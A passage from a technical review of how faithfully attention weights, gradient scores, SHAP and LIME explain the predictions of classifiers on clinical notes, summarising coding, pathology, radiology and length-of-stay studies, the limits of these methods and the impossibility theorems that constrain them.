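Jain and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights, or searched for very different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. In most cases the prediction barely changed. For one note, the output was 0.694 with the original weights and 0.699 with the altered ones. The researchers concluded that attention weights should not generally be treated as meaningful explanations of predictions from clinical notes.

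That conclusion is a reasonable warning, but the experiments don't identify a better method. A low correlation means that attention and gradients can't both rank the words correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that gradients have problems of their own. Altering the weights shows that the model could have reached the same output by attending to other words, but not that it didn't use the words it did attend to, which can only be tested by changing the note.

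### Medical coding

Edin and colleagues ran this test on a coding classifier and report that no earlier study of explainable medical coding had assessed faithfulness. They trained the classifier on about 48,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. For testing, they used MDACE, a set of 302 MIMIC-III cases in which people had marked the words that justify each code. The test set had only 61 summaries, but each had about 14 codes to explain.

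The classifier is a transformer whose last attention layer has a separate set of weights for each code. The researchers trained it in five ways, ten times each from different random starting points. The standard scheme used only the codes. A supervised scheme also trained the attention weights to match the marked evidence. The other three schemes were designed to make the model ignore irrelevant words. One penalised large gradients, another added small adversarial perturbations to the embeddings, and the third hid about 90% of the input.

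Attention and gradient scores both made mistakes, but rarely the same ones. The researchers therefore introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies the two. The score of token *n* for a given code is

*a*ₙ × ‖*x*ₙ ⊙ ∂*F*/∂*x*ₙ‖

where *a*ₙ is the token's attention weight for that code, *x*ₙ its embedding and *F* the output for the code. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number, and the bars denote the norm of the result. Suppose a stray bracket has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient part of 0.01, while "hypertension" has 0.10 and 0.20. Attention alone ranks the bracket first. AttInGrad gives it 0.003 and "hypertension" 0.020, so the order reverses.

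The table shows averages over ten runs of the standard model. F1 measures how well an explanation matches the marked evidence, using a cutoff tuned on separate notes. An explanation is empty if no token reaches the cutoff.

| Score | F1 (%) | Empty explanations (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 64.7 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
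| Gradient times input | 31.6 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

AttInGrad matched the human annotations best and left the fewest codes without a highlight. The F1 scores understate how useful the highlights would be to a coder, because the annotators did not mark every piece of evidence. If a summary mentions hypertension three times and the annotator marked only the first, a highlight on the second counts as an error. Many of the empty explanations were for codes the model had failed to predict. For correctly predicted codes, 9.1% of attention's explanations were empty, compared with 0.2% of AttInGrad's.

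The researchers measured faithfulness by masking tokens in steps and averaging the drops in predicted probability, each as a share of the original probability. Comprehensiveness is the average drop from masking up to 100 top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency is the average drop from keeping at most 100 of them and masking the rest. With tokens ranked by gradient times input, masking the top tokens lowered the probability by 75% on average, compared with 3% for random tokens. Keeping only the top tokens lowered it by 17%, compared with 92% for keeping only random tokens.

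These large differences are the best available evidence that gradient scores identify words that affect a clinical classifier's predictions. But the random control was easy to beat. A hundred tokens are a small share of a discharge summary, and the evidence for a code is often only a word or two, so random masking will usually miss it.

The averages also don't show how much the few top-ranked words contribute, which a coder who sees five highlighted words needs to know. Comprehensiveness would be 0.75 if masking the 25 top-ranked tokens changed nothing and masking the next one removed the whole prediction. A less extreme version could easily occur in a summary that mentions the same disease in several sections, because the probability may stay high until the last mention is masked.

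No method was best on both faithfulness measures. AttInGrad had the highest comprehensiveness under all five training schemes, while the gradient methods had better sufficiency than attention under all five. Attention therefore ranks many influential tokens highly but gives low scores to others that the prediction also depends on. Attention was also less stable across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 F1 points compared with 1.2 for gradient times input, so two hospitals that trained the same model could get attention highlights of noticeably different quality.

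Training on marked evidence raised the F1 of attention from 36.6 to 42.2, but raised the F1 of gradient times input only from 31.6 to 32.0. If the model had learned to use better evidence, both scores should have clearly improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that the supervised training mostly made the attention weights a better explanation and changed the model's logic little. The schemes meant to discourage irrelevant words had little effect, adding at most 1.5 points to the F1 of gradient times input.

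They also report that the supervised model with attention had a sufficiency of 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 of AttInGrad on the model trained with hidden input. This comparison is doubtful because the figures come from different models, and the researchers question two earlier studies for making the same kind of comparison.

### Punctuation among the top-ranked tokens

Attention often gave high scores to tokens without letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. These made up 32.2% of all tokens in the MDACE test notes but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. Both F1 and comprehensiveness were lower in training runs where these tokens took up more of attention's top five places. For gradient times input, comprehensiveness had no such relation to these tokens.

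Edin and colleagues set the scores of punctuation tokens to zero. F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 for attention and from 41.5 to 42.4 for AttInGrad, while it stayed almost the same for gradient times input, at 31.7. AttInGrad still scored higher than attention, so filtering out punctuation accounts for only part of its advantage.

A display would almost certainly hide these tokens. Hiding them makes the list easier to read, but the model may store information from other words at those positions. If it does, the filter removes a sign that the attention weights are misleading. The researchers report F1 for the filtered scores but not comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so the gain they measured is in plausibility.

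None of these results test whether a score's sign correctly shows that a term raised or lowered the predicted probability. The researchers took the norm of every gradient-based score, including integrated gradients, which removes the sign, and attention weights have no sign. Their faithfulness formulas also count any rise in probability as zero. This may matter little to a coder who wants to find the relevant passage, but a list of reasons for and against a diagnosis would need separate evidence.

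The study is also limited to one hospital and one model design. LIME and a version of SHAP took about 45 minutes per summary on a fast graphics processor, so the researchers tried them on only one trained model. LIME's F1 on that model was 36.1, between 34.4 for integrated gradients and 39.9 for AttInGrad.

### Documents that repeat their evidence

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a classifier depends on the passages that experts consider decisive. The models classify cancer pathology reports from three US registries by where the cancer may have started, with 69 possible sites. Specialists had marked 99,125 passages that justified the site, averaging about 14 words in reports of almost 600.

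The researchers trained one model on the marked passages alone, one on the reports without those passages, and one on the full reports. All three then classified full reports.

| Training text | Accuracy | F1, averaged over cancer sites |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages only | 0.801 | 0.437 |
| Reports without the marked passages | 0.881 | 0.553 |
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |

Removing the passages that experts had marked as evidence barely reduced accuracy. The F1 score, which weights rare and common cancers equally, fell slightly more. The rest of the report evidently contains enough information to learn the task, either because it restates the diagnosis or because it includes clues that a specialist wouldn't cite. A model that relies on those clues could be accurate, but a faithful explanation of it would match the marked passages poorly.

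The low accuracy from marked passages alone is harder to interpret. That model learned from fragments of a dozen words but was tested on whole reports, which differ from the fragments in length and style. The specialists marked evidence only when they disagreed with an earlier program's choice of site, so these reports may be unusually difficult. Because Metzner and colleagues trained a new model for each kind of text, the experiment shows what a model can learn without the passages, not which words the full-report model uses. They compared the marked passages with attention weights, but not with gradients.

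*Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal* found similar redundancy with BERT classifiers. They were about as accurate on the whole report as they were when given only the five words SHAP or LIME ranked most important, or when given the report with those five words removed.

When several sets of words in a note would each support the same prediction, an explanation that lists only one set can score very high on sufficiency and low on comprehensiveness, and neither score is a mistake. A reader who sees "stroke" in the list may assume that the prediction depends on it, even though deleting it would not change the prediction.

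Integrated gradients did worse in the same study. Accuracy on the listed words alone fell from about 0.90 to 0.70, and the paper concludes that the method failed to identify the words that matter without their context. This fits poorly with the coding study, where the tokens chosen by integrated gradients preserved most of the predicted probability. But the coding study allowed up to 100 tokens and measured probabilities, while this one used a handful of words and measured accuracy. A method might include the most important words in its top 100 but not rank them in its top five.

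### Short radiology orders

Words in a short text are less likely to carry the same information. *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models* reports a test that removes words from the brief reasons doctors give for ordering brain scans. The researchers trained BERT models on about 88,000 orders from one institution to choose among ten imaging protocols. They scored the words with integrated gradients, keeping the sign of each score.

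They then removed up to four words from each order, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the F1 score of BERT's choices. Removing the most important words lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.62, while removing the least important lowered it only to 0.86. Three other BERT-type models gave similar results.

This result is good evidence that the top of the ranking matters more than the bottom, though the researchers call it strong evidence that the scores are valid. Unlike the coding study, it concerns the first few words. But the least important words are a lenient control, because any method that ranks medical terms above filler words would pass. An order such as "history of breast cancer, new headache, rule out mass" has several of each. Removing random medical terms as a comparison would show whether integrated gradients ranks the decisive medical terms above the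 others.

The test also does not check whether the signs of the scores are correct. The paper does not specify whether the "least important" words are those with scores near zero or those with the most negative scores. If they were the most negative, removing them should have raised the probability of the chosen protocol, but the F1 score would not show this because it reflects only whether the final choice was correct.

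One radiologist also rated the importance of words for each protocol. For brain tumours and infections, BERT gave weight to "rule" and "date", but the radiologist did not. "Rule" probably comes from "rule out". For seizures, BERT gave little weight to "hippocampus" and "temporal lobe", which the radiologist considered important. The researchers attribute the weight BERT gave to generic words to bias in the model. A separate removal test on "rule" and "date" could have confirmed that the model depends on them.

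### Length of stay and the lower-ranked words

Miok and colleagues examined the lowest-ranked terms as well as the highest-ranked ones. Their classifier reads the first 1,024 tokens of a discharge summary and predicts whether a patient with kidney stones will have a long or short hospital stay. They explained its predictions with LIME, not gradients, so their results are only indirect evidence about gradient-based rankings.

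For 20 test summaries, LIME's ten top-ranked words were removed one at a time, and the effect was compared with that of removing random words. Removing the top one or two words usually lowered the probability of the predicted class sharply. After three or four, further removals made little difference. Removing random words lowered the probability more gradually.

They conclude that a few words drive the prediction and that readers may overinterpret the rest. This is plausible and supports showing short lists. But removing the top-ranked words first can't fully separate weak words from redundant ones. The fifth word might matter a great deal while the first four are still in the note, or its effect might not show because the probability can't fall any further. Removing the lower-ranked words first, while keeping the top four, would help distinguish these cases.

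The researchers also treat the function words that LIME ranked high, such as "no" and "and", as uninformative. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* describes a similar result for patient safety incident reports. LIME attributed a correct classification of an equipment problem to "our", "handle" and "or", and the paper concludes that the classifier relied on irrelevant words.

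Both conclusions go further than the evidence. A function word may rank near the top because the model uses it or because LIME scored it wrongly, and only a test on the model can distinguish the two. Some of these words may also be relevant. "Handle" names a part of many devices, and "or" could be a lower-case "OR", the usual abbreviation for operating room.

Another demonstration used one invented note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain, diabetes and kidney disease. LIME made 500 versions by hiding random words, and the classifier gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One version that scored 0.778 was missing "chest" and "dyspnea" and read in part "Vitals. Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin."

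Miok and colleagues see this as a flaw in methods that alter the text, because the explanation depends on the model's output for nonsensical text. The concern is justified, but the percentage is weak evidence of how common the problem is. They don't give the probability for the intact note, so the damaged versions may have scored higher or lower. The intact note was also unlike the training data, which consisted entirely of discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. A confident prediction for a damaged version may be due to the unfamiliar kind of note as much as to the missing words.

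### Supporting and opposing words

Lokker (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, tested each sign separately. The classifier predicts whether a published study of a treatment meets standards of methodological rigour. The sample of 200 studies had equal numbers from each tenth of the range of predicted probabilities, so it included more difficult cases than usual. The classifier was right on 70.5% of the sample, compared with 87.9% of ordinary validation data.

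The test masked the words with positive scores step by step and averaged the resulting drops in the probability of rigour. It then masked the words with negative scores and averaged the resulting increases. Higher values are better in both columns. The two GPT-4o rows come from different prompts.

| Score | Words with positive scores | Words with negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.026 |
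| SHAP | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, given word positions only | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, given the words | 0.049 | −0.021 |

Integrated gradients were better at finding supporting words and SHAP was better at finding opposing ones. Both methods gave sensible examples, such as "randomized" and "blind" for rigour and "pilot" against it. But masking the opposing words raised the probability by only about 0.03 on average, roughly a tenth of the effect of masking the supporting words.

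Part of this gap probably comes from the masking itself. A text made only of padding had a probability of 11.7%, so hiding any words is likely to lower most predictions, which makes supporting words look stronger and opposing words look weaker. The study had no random control, but the GPT-4o rows are a rough substitute because those scores had almost no correlation with the others. Masking lowered the probability whether GPT-4o had labeled the words supporting or opposing. Compared with that decline, a rise of 0.026 or 0.037 is some evidence that the negative signs are right more often than not.

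The padding text was also the baseline for integrated gradients, so its low probability affects those scores directly. By completeness, a text's scores sum to the difference between the model's output for that text and its output for the baseline, so the total must be positive for most texts in the sample. Lokker acknowledges that this may inflate the importance of supporting words. A baseline with a probability near 0.5 might give a different balance of supporting and opposing words, but the study didn't try one.

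Integrated gradients and SHAP had nearly the same overall result on the removal test, 0.225 and 0.222, but the correlation between the scores they assigned was only 0.367. Two methods can therefore do equally well on the test and still show readers different words, so a hospital could not use the overall result alone to choose between them.

GPT-4o failed as an explainer even though it could experiment on the classifier. It was given the effect of masking each word separately, then chose at least 100 further combinations to mask before assigning the scores. Reversing the sign of every score did not help, so swapped signs alone do not explain the failure. The version tested dates from November 2024, and newer models might do better.

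*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, also keeps the signs of its scores. It averages the signed scores for each word and separately averages their absolute values. Its faithfulness tests are for positively scored words. The deletion test masks these words and measures how much the probability of dementia falls. The insertion test starts from the masked text, restores the words and measures how much the probability rises. By these definitions, restoring the words brings back the original text, so both tests give the same number and passing both is no stronger evidence than passing one.

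### Generative models

The literature seems to contain no removal tests of word scores for generative models on real patient notes. The diabetes study that scored tokens for a contrast between HIGH and LOW risk used four generative models, but its short descriptions came from a table of measurements. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) audits the step-by-step reasoning that open-weight models write when they answer medical questions, which is a different kind of explanation from a score for each word in a note. It uses public question sets without patient data and describes its method as a research probe that isn't validated for clinical use.

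Results for BERT-type classifiers may not apply to generative models, whose answers also depend on their instructions and can take many forms. A removal test would have to keep the instructions fixed, delete words only from the note, and measure the combined probability of all acceptable answers.

### Untested methods, tasks and signs

The table compares four of the removal tests. None of them combines patient notes, signed gradient scores, separate tests for each sign and a random control.

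| Study | Text | Scores | Signs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edin and colleagues | Discharge summaries | Attention and gradients | Dropped | Random scores |
| Miok and colleagues | Discharge summaries | LIME | Not tested separately | Random words |
| *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models* | Radiology orders | Integrated gradients | Not tested separately | Least important words |
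| Lokker | Journal studies | Integrated gradients, SHAP, GPT-4o | Tested separately | No random control |

The tests also did not evaluate the list that a clinician would see. They removed tokens or words according to their raw scores, whereas a display may merge word pieces, drop function words and apply a threshold. If the software hides a third of the influential tokens, the shortened list may not be faithful even if the full ranking is. Testing the displayed list would mean deleting exactly the words it shows.

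The existing results on coding are hard to transfer to predictions of death. One mention of a disease can be enough to assign a code, but a patient's risk of death may depend on many weak clues spread over several notes. Deleting any five words might then barely change the prediction, even if their saliency scores were accurate.

Most intensive care patients survive, so most of a mortality model's predictions will be low. To explain a low risk, the display must show the opposing terms, which have the least evidence behind them. At a predicted risk of 2%, removing an opposing term that halved the odds raises the probability only to about 4%, so a test on these patients would have to measure the change in log-odds.

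## Why gradient scores can misstate what a language model uses

A saliency score can misrepresent a word's effect even when the software calculates it correctly. A gradient measures how the model's output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay the same, but that output depends on how words combine. One mention of a disease can stand in for another, and "no" can cancel "fever". Each kind of combination causes a different kind of error, so a method that avoids one may still make another.

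### Repeated evidence

Discharge summaries often mention a disease several times. Suppose a note mentions sepsis twice, and either mention is enough for the classifier to assign the code. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 for a mention that is present and 0 for one that is missing. The output is

*f* = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)

With both mentions present, *f* is 1. Its slope is 1 − *x*₂ for the first mention and 1 − *x*₁ for the second, so both slopes are 0. The plain gradient and gradient times input therefore give both mentions a score of zero, although they are the only evidence in the note. Deleting one mention leaves *f* at 1, while deleting both lowers it to 0.

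Integrated gradients avoid these zeros because they average the slopes along a route that starts from a baseline without either mention. Each slope averages 0.5 over the route, so each mention gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1. But very different models can produce the same pair of scores, as three functions of two words show.

| How the words combine | Integrated gradients, each word | Gradient times input, each word | Fall after deleting one word | Fall after deleting both |
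|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each word adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both words are necessary | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reader who sees two words with scores of 0.5 can't tell whether deleting one of them would leave the output unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero. Gradient times input matches the effect of deleting one word in all three rows, because each function is linear in each word separately. But its scores for the two words add up to the wrong total in the first and last rows.

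Trained models rarely produce an exact zero. If one mention gives a probability of 0.9 and two give 0.99, gradient times input on a formula of this kind is 0.09 for each mention, and many displays would hide such a low score. Using log-odds as the target removes the flattening caused by the upper limit on probability, but it doesn't help when the second mention really adds nothing.

Integrated gradients have a different problem with long notes. If any one of *k* mentions is enough to produce the prediction, each gets a score of 1/*k*. Five mentions of sepsis would get 0.2 each, and a threshold of 0.3 would hide all five while showing a less important word that occurred once and scored 0.35. Bakumenko and colleagues' system combines repeated words into one entry with the highest score, which would still be 0.2. Adding the scores would give 1.0, but it would also favour common words whose many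 small scores are mostly noise. A more direct check is to delete every mention of sepsis at once, including synonyms such as "septic", and run the model again.

### Negated findings

The phrase "no fever" causes a different problem. Let the output be

*f* = fever × (1 − no)

where each word is again 1 if present and 0 if absent. The output is 0 for a blank note and 0 for "no fever", so there is no change to explain. Along the route from the blank note, the slope for "fever" is 1 − α, which averages +0.5, and the slope for "no" is −α, which averages −0.5. Integrated gradients therefore give "fever" a score of +0.5 and "no" a score of −0.5. SHAP gives the same scores, because it averages over the two orders in which the words could appear.

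The scores correctly add up to 0, but "fever" is now a supporting term even though deleting it doesn't change the output. Deleting "no" raises the output by 1, twice the size of its score. A display that lists only supporting terms or filters out short words would show "fever" for a patient who doesn't have one. Gradient times input gets this case right, with 0 for "fever" and −1 for "no", but it gave zero to both mentions of sepsis.

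Software can reduce the error by joining a negation to the next word, since "no fever" then has a combined score of 0. This works less well when one negation covers a list, as in "denies fever, chills or chest pain". If each finding would add 1 to the output without the negation, integrated gradients give each finding +0.5 and "denies" −1.5. Joining the first two words gives "denies fever" a score of −1.0 and leaves "chills" and "chest pain" as supporting terms with +0.5 each. The software has to join "denies" to all three findings to get 0.

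A language model won't follow this formula exactly, so the size of the error will vary. Developers can measure the error by deleting the whole negated phrase. If the prediction doesn't change, neither "fever" nor "no fever" belongs on the highlight list.

### The choice of baseline

Both calculations used a blank note as the baseline. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much another choice can change the scores. Its classifiers answer multiple-choice medical questions and can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. If B alone gets 0.1, C alone gets 0.1 and the pair gets 0.8, the probability of C could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The target score is the width of that range, here 0.8, so the explanation concerns the model's uncertainty about an answer, not its choice of a class such as a diagnosis.

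One synthetic question described a patient with a fictional condition and included a test result that distinguished between two plausible answers. The test result took up eight of the 205 tokens. When the baselines were 128 other questions, integrated gradients gave the test result 2.07% of the total score magnitude, less than the 3.9% it would have had if every token had scored the same. When the baseline was the same question without the test result, the test result's share rose to 52.59%, and one of its tokens ranked first.

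The higher figure partly follows from the formula, so it is weaker evidence of success than it appears. Every score is multiplied by *x* − *x*′, the difference between the note and the baseline, so a word that is identical in both scores exactly zero. Most of the question was identical in the two versions, so only a few positions could receive a nonzero score.

Preparing the baseline also changed the difference the scores explained. When the model processed both versions normally, adding the test result narrowed the range by 0.479. To compare the two texts position by position, the researchers had to stretch the shorter one to fit the longer one. The original question's range was 0.003 wider than the stretched text's. The scores added up almost exactly to 0.003, so they passed the completeness check while explaining the wrong difference. The same step shifted the difference by 0.20 to 0.54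 in the three other questions the researchers tried.

Nobody knows what share the test result should have had. Achara and colleagues later found that the order of the answers revealed some of the labels in their synthetic data, so the model may not have relied on the test result at all. The example shows that the choice of baseline matters a great deal, but not which of the two was better.

The same experiments show that token rankings can be stable even when the scores are inaccurate. With a baseline of zero embeddings, repeated calculations ranked the tokens almost identically, with a typical correlation of 0.98. But the sum of the scores differed from the correct total by 0.64, for an output that can only range from 0 to 1. Using more steps between the baseline and the input reduces this kind of error, but a developer who checked only the ranking would not know that more steps were necessary.

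A blank baseline helps explain why the predicted risk for a clinical note differs from the model's output for no text. Using a typical patient's note as the baseline helps explain why this patient's risk is unusual, but any word that appears at the same position in both notes gets a score of zero. Developers can run the model on the baseline to see what difference they are explaining, then check whether a word's score keeps the same sign under several reasonable baselines.

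### Information that moves between tokens

A transformer's later layers work with mixtures of words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive the numbers at each position were to every input token. The original token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of that sensitivity after the first of the 12 layers and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original.

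These percentages make the mixing look more complete than it is. Brunner and colleagues calculated them from gradient norms, which are almost never zero, so dozens of unrelated words each get a small share. Their texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be about 1.7%. The original token was therefore still much more influential than a typical one. They could also identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's numbers.

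Mixing is a serious problem for displays of attention weights. Suppose the last layer gives a full stop a weight of 0.8 and "sepsis" a weight of 0.2, so the display highlights the full stop. If nine tenths of the information at the full stop came from "sepsis", then "sepsis" contributes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 and the full stop only 0.08. Edin and colleagues suspect something similar happens in their medical coding model, whose attention often favoured punctuation.

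This error affects gradients taken at an inner layer, such as those in the diabetes study. Gradients with respect to the input embeddings avoid it because the chain rule traces the information back to the word it came from.

Long notes make attention weights even less informative. If two positions hold the same information, weights of 0.6 and 0.2 have the same effect as weights of 0.2 and 0.6. Brunner and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is unavoidable when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions. BERT's heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel within each layer, have 64 dimensions, so for nearly any clinical note infinitely many sets of weights would give the same output. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the weights are only one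 part of each layer, and proposes a score that covers the whole layer.

### Self-repair in attention

Redundancy can also hide a word's influence inside the attention calculation. A transformer computes an attention score for each position, then uses the softmax function to turn these scores into weights that add up to 1, so lowering one score raises all the other weights. When several positions hold similar information, the others make up for the one that loses weight. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

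They derive the slope of the output *z* with respect to the attention score *a*ⱼ:

∂*z* / ∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ × Σ *s*ₖ (*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ), summed over all other positions *k*

Here *s* is a position's weight and *g* is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. Suppose two mentions of sepsis have weights of 0.49 each, a filler word has 0.02, and the output is the total weight on sepsis, 0.98. Then *g* is 1 for both mentions and 0 for the filler word. The slope of the output with respect to the first mention's attention score is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01. Blocking that score lowers the output only from 0.98 to 0.96, because the second mention takes over most of the weight, but blocking both scores lowers it to 0.

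The two mentions keep some of their gradient because their content also reaches the output directly. The loss of gradient mainly affects whatever directs attention to them. If "worsening" earlier in the sentence makes the model attend to both mentions, the saliency score for "worsening" may be far too low. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every text they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per text, depending on the model and dataset.

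Multiplication inside the model causes the opposite error. Attention scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input. In the paper's example, an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give 12 and by 5 to give 15, and the product of these two factors is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the change once through each factor. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give the correct 180.

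Layer normalisation can also compensate for a removed contribution, because it rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. A simplified version divides each number by the vector's length, so contributions of 3 and 4, which give a length of 5, become 0.6 and 0.8. If the 3 is removed, the 4 becomes 1.0 instead of 0.8, and this increase can hide part of the loss.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes how the software calculates gradients but not the model's predictions. It flattens the attention weights, treats the normalisation factor as fixed and halves the gradient at each multiplication. In the sepsis example, flattening changes the weights from 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The filler word then counts for more in the formula, which raises the gradient from about 0.01 to about 0.04, still far below the effect of blocking both scores.

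GIM was tested on seven large language models and six text datasets. The dataset closest to medicine was SciFact, where the model checks claims against scientific abstracts. With Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness was 0.67 for GIM, 0.50 for integrated gradients and 0.40 for gradient times input. AttnLRP, which also adjusts the gradients, scored 0.65.

Most of the improvement came from halving, which corrects for double counting, and from the normalisation correction. With a smaller Llama model on the same task, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.74. It fell to 0.34 without halving, to 0.51 without the normalisation correction and to 0.72 without the correction for attention self-repair. Self-repair is common, but in these tests it caused much less error than double counting. Halving is a crude fix, however, because a word may affect one side of a product more than the other.

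GIM has done less well on hospital data. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanation methods on three models that used diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV. Each model was tested on three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each method was scored on comprehensiveness and sufficiency together. Integrated gradients did better than random scores in all nine combinations of task and model, and better than GIM in eight. GIM did worse than random scores in two.

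These models were much smaller than the ones GIM was designed for, and their input was not text, so the result doesn't settle which method is better for clinical notes. But it is a good reason to test a correction on the hospital's own model before relying on it. Fan and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a baseline, did worse than random scores in three combinations, all with attention-based models. They suggest that self-repair is the likely cause, but did not test this separately.

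### Retrained models

A hospital that retrains its classifier may get different highlights for the same note. Among the ten copies of the medical coding model, attention highlights varied most in quality. Integrated gradients also varied, and their agreement with the human annotations had a standard deviation of 3.2 F1 points, more than twice that of gradient times input.

Edin and colleagues suggest why attention is unstable. Training rewards correct codes regardless of where the model stores information. One copy of the model may collect the evidence for a code at "sepsis" and another at the next comma, so their attention highlights differ even if both rely on the same word.

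The copies may also actually use different words. Developers can test this by deleting one copy's highlighted words from the note and running the other copy on what remains. If the second copy's prediction falls as much as it does when its own highlighted words are deleted, the two copies probably rely on much the same evidence.

Scores averaged over several copies of a model are more stable, but they may not describe the model in use. Suppose one copy relies only on "sepsis" and another only on "lactate". The average gives each word a score of 0.5. This is correct for a system that averages the two copies' outputs, because integrated gradients are linear, but it is wrong for either copy alone.

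### Gradients that mislead by design

A developer can also make gradient scores misleading on purpose, as Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They altered BERT models so that the gradients pointed to irrelevant words, while the predictions hardly changed. In a test on film reviews, the original and altered models agreed on 99% of the predictions. The first word of the sentence had the highest gradient score in 8.3% of cases before the change and in 99.5% afterwards.

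This is possible because a slope can be large where the output barely changes. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000*x*) to a model's output never changes it by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope by as much as 1. Integrated gradients average out most of this effect because their scores must add up to the actual change in the output. Integrated gradients therefore ranked the first word highest in only 2.8% of cases for the altered model, compared with 2.2% before. But when the researchers also trained the original model to have weak gradients, the figure rose to 47.8%.

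The main risk is in audits, where an outsider uses highlights to look for bias. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a gender-biased model to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians'. After they altered the model, the gradient scores of pronouns such as "he" and "her" fell below those of the average word, although the model was no less biased. An auditor could have tested for the bias by changing the pronouns in a biography and checking whether the prediction changed. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so this alteration doesn't affect them, though other researchers have found ways to mislead both.

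### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient in several of these comparisons, but the theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for complete and linear methods applies to both integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorem concerns using a feature's score to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near a particular input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls.

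The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of models can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Let specificity be the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model in the class. For any rule based on the scores, the theorem states that

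specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on these scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

Two models that each use a single feature illustrate the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the patient's value 1. In the first model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. In the second, it rises from 0 to 1.0 at the halfway point and then falls to 0.5. Completeness requires a score of +0.5 for both, because each output ends 0.5 above its baseline. But a small increase in the patient's value would raise the first output and lower the second. The score misses this difference because it depends on how the output changes all the way from the baseline, rather than only near the patient's value.

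A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For one simple family of curves, they proved that the score has the wrong sign for the local slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but did not test text. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test of whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

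The theorem applies less directly to deleting words, because its proof requires a feature with more than a few possible values, and a word is either in the note or not. But the three functions in the earlier table show that the problem remains. Integrated gradients gave 0.5 to each word in all three, but deleting one word lowered the output by 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the function.

The theorems don't rule out every use of gradient scores. All the common methods describe a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. Integrated gradients are also exact when the note and the baseline differ in only one word, because completeness then assigns the whole change in output to that word. In that case, though, running the model on both texts and comparing the outputs gives the same answer without gradients.

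Running the model repeatedly works for larger changes too, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes. Suppose the output never changes faster than *L* per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. With *n* randomly chosen test values, the chance of detecting it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

For *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the change with 92% probability. For ten features that may act together, the number of runs rises to about 20,000.

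Each highlighted word can be either kept or deleted, so ten words have 1,024 possible combinations. A classifier that takes a tenth of a second per note could run all of them in under two minutes. Unlike a single score per word, the results would show whether two mentions of sepsis can replace each other and whether "fever" matters only without "no".

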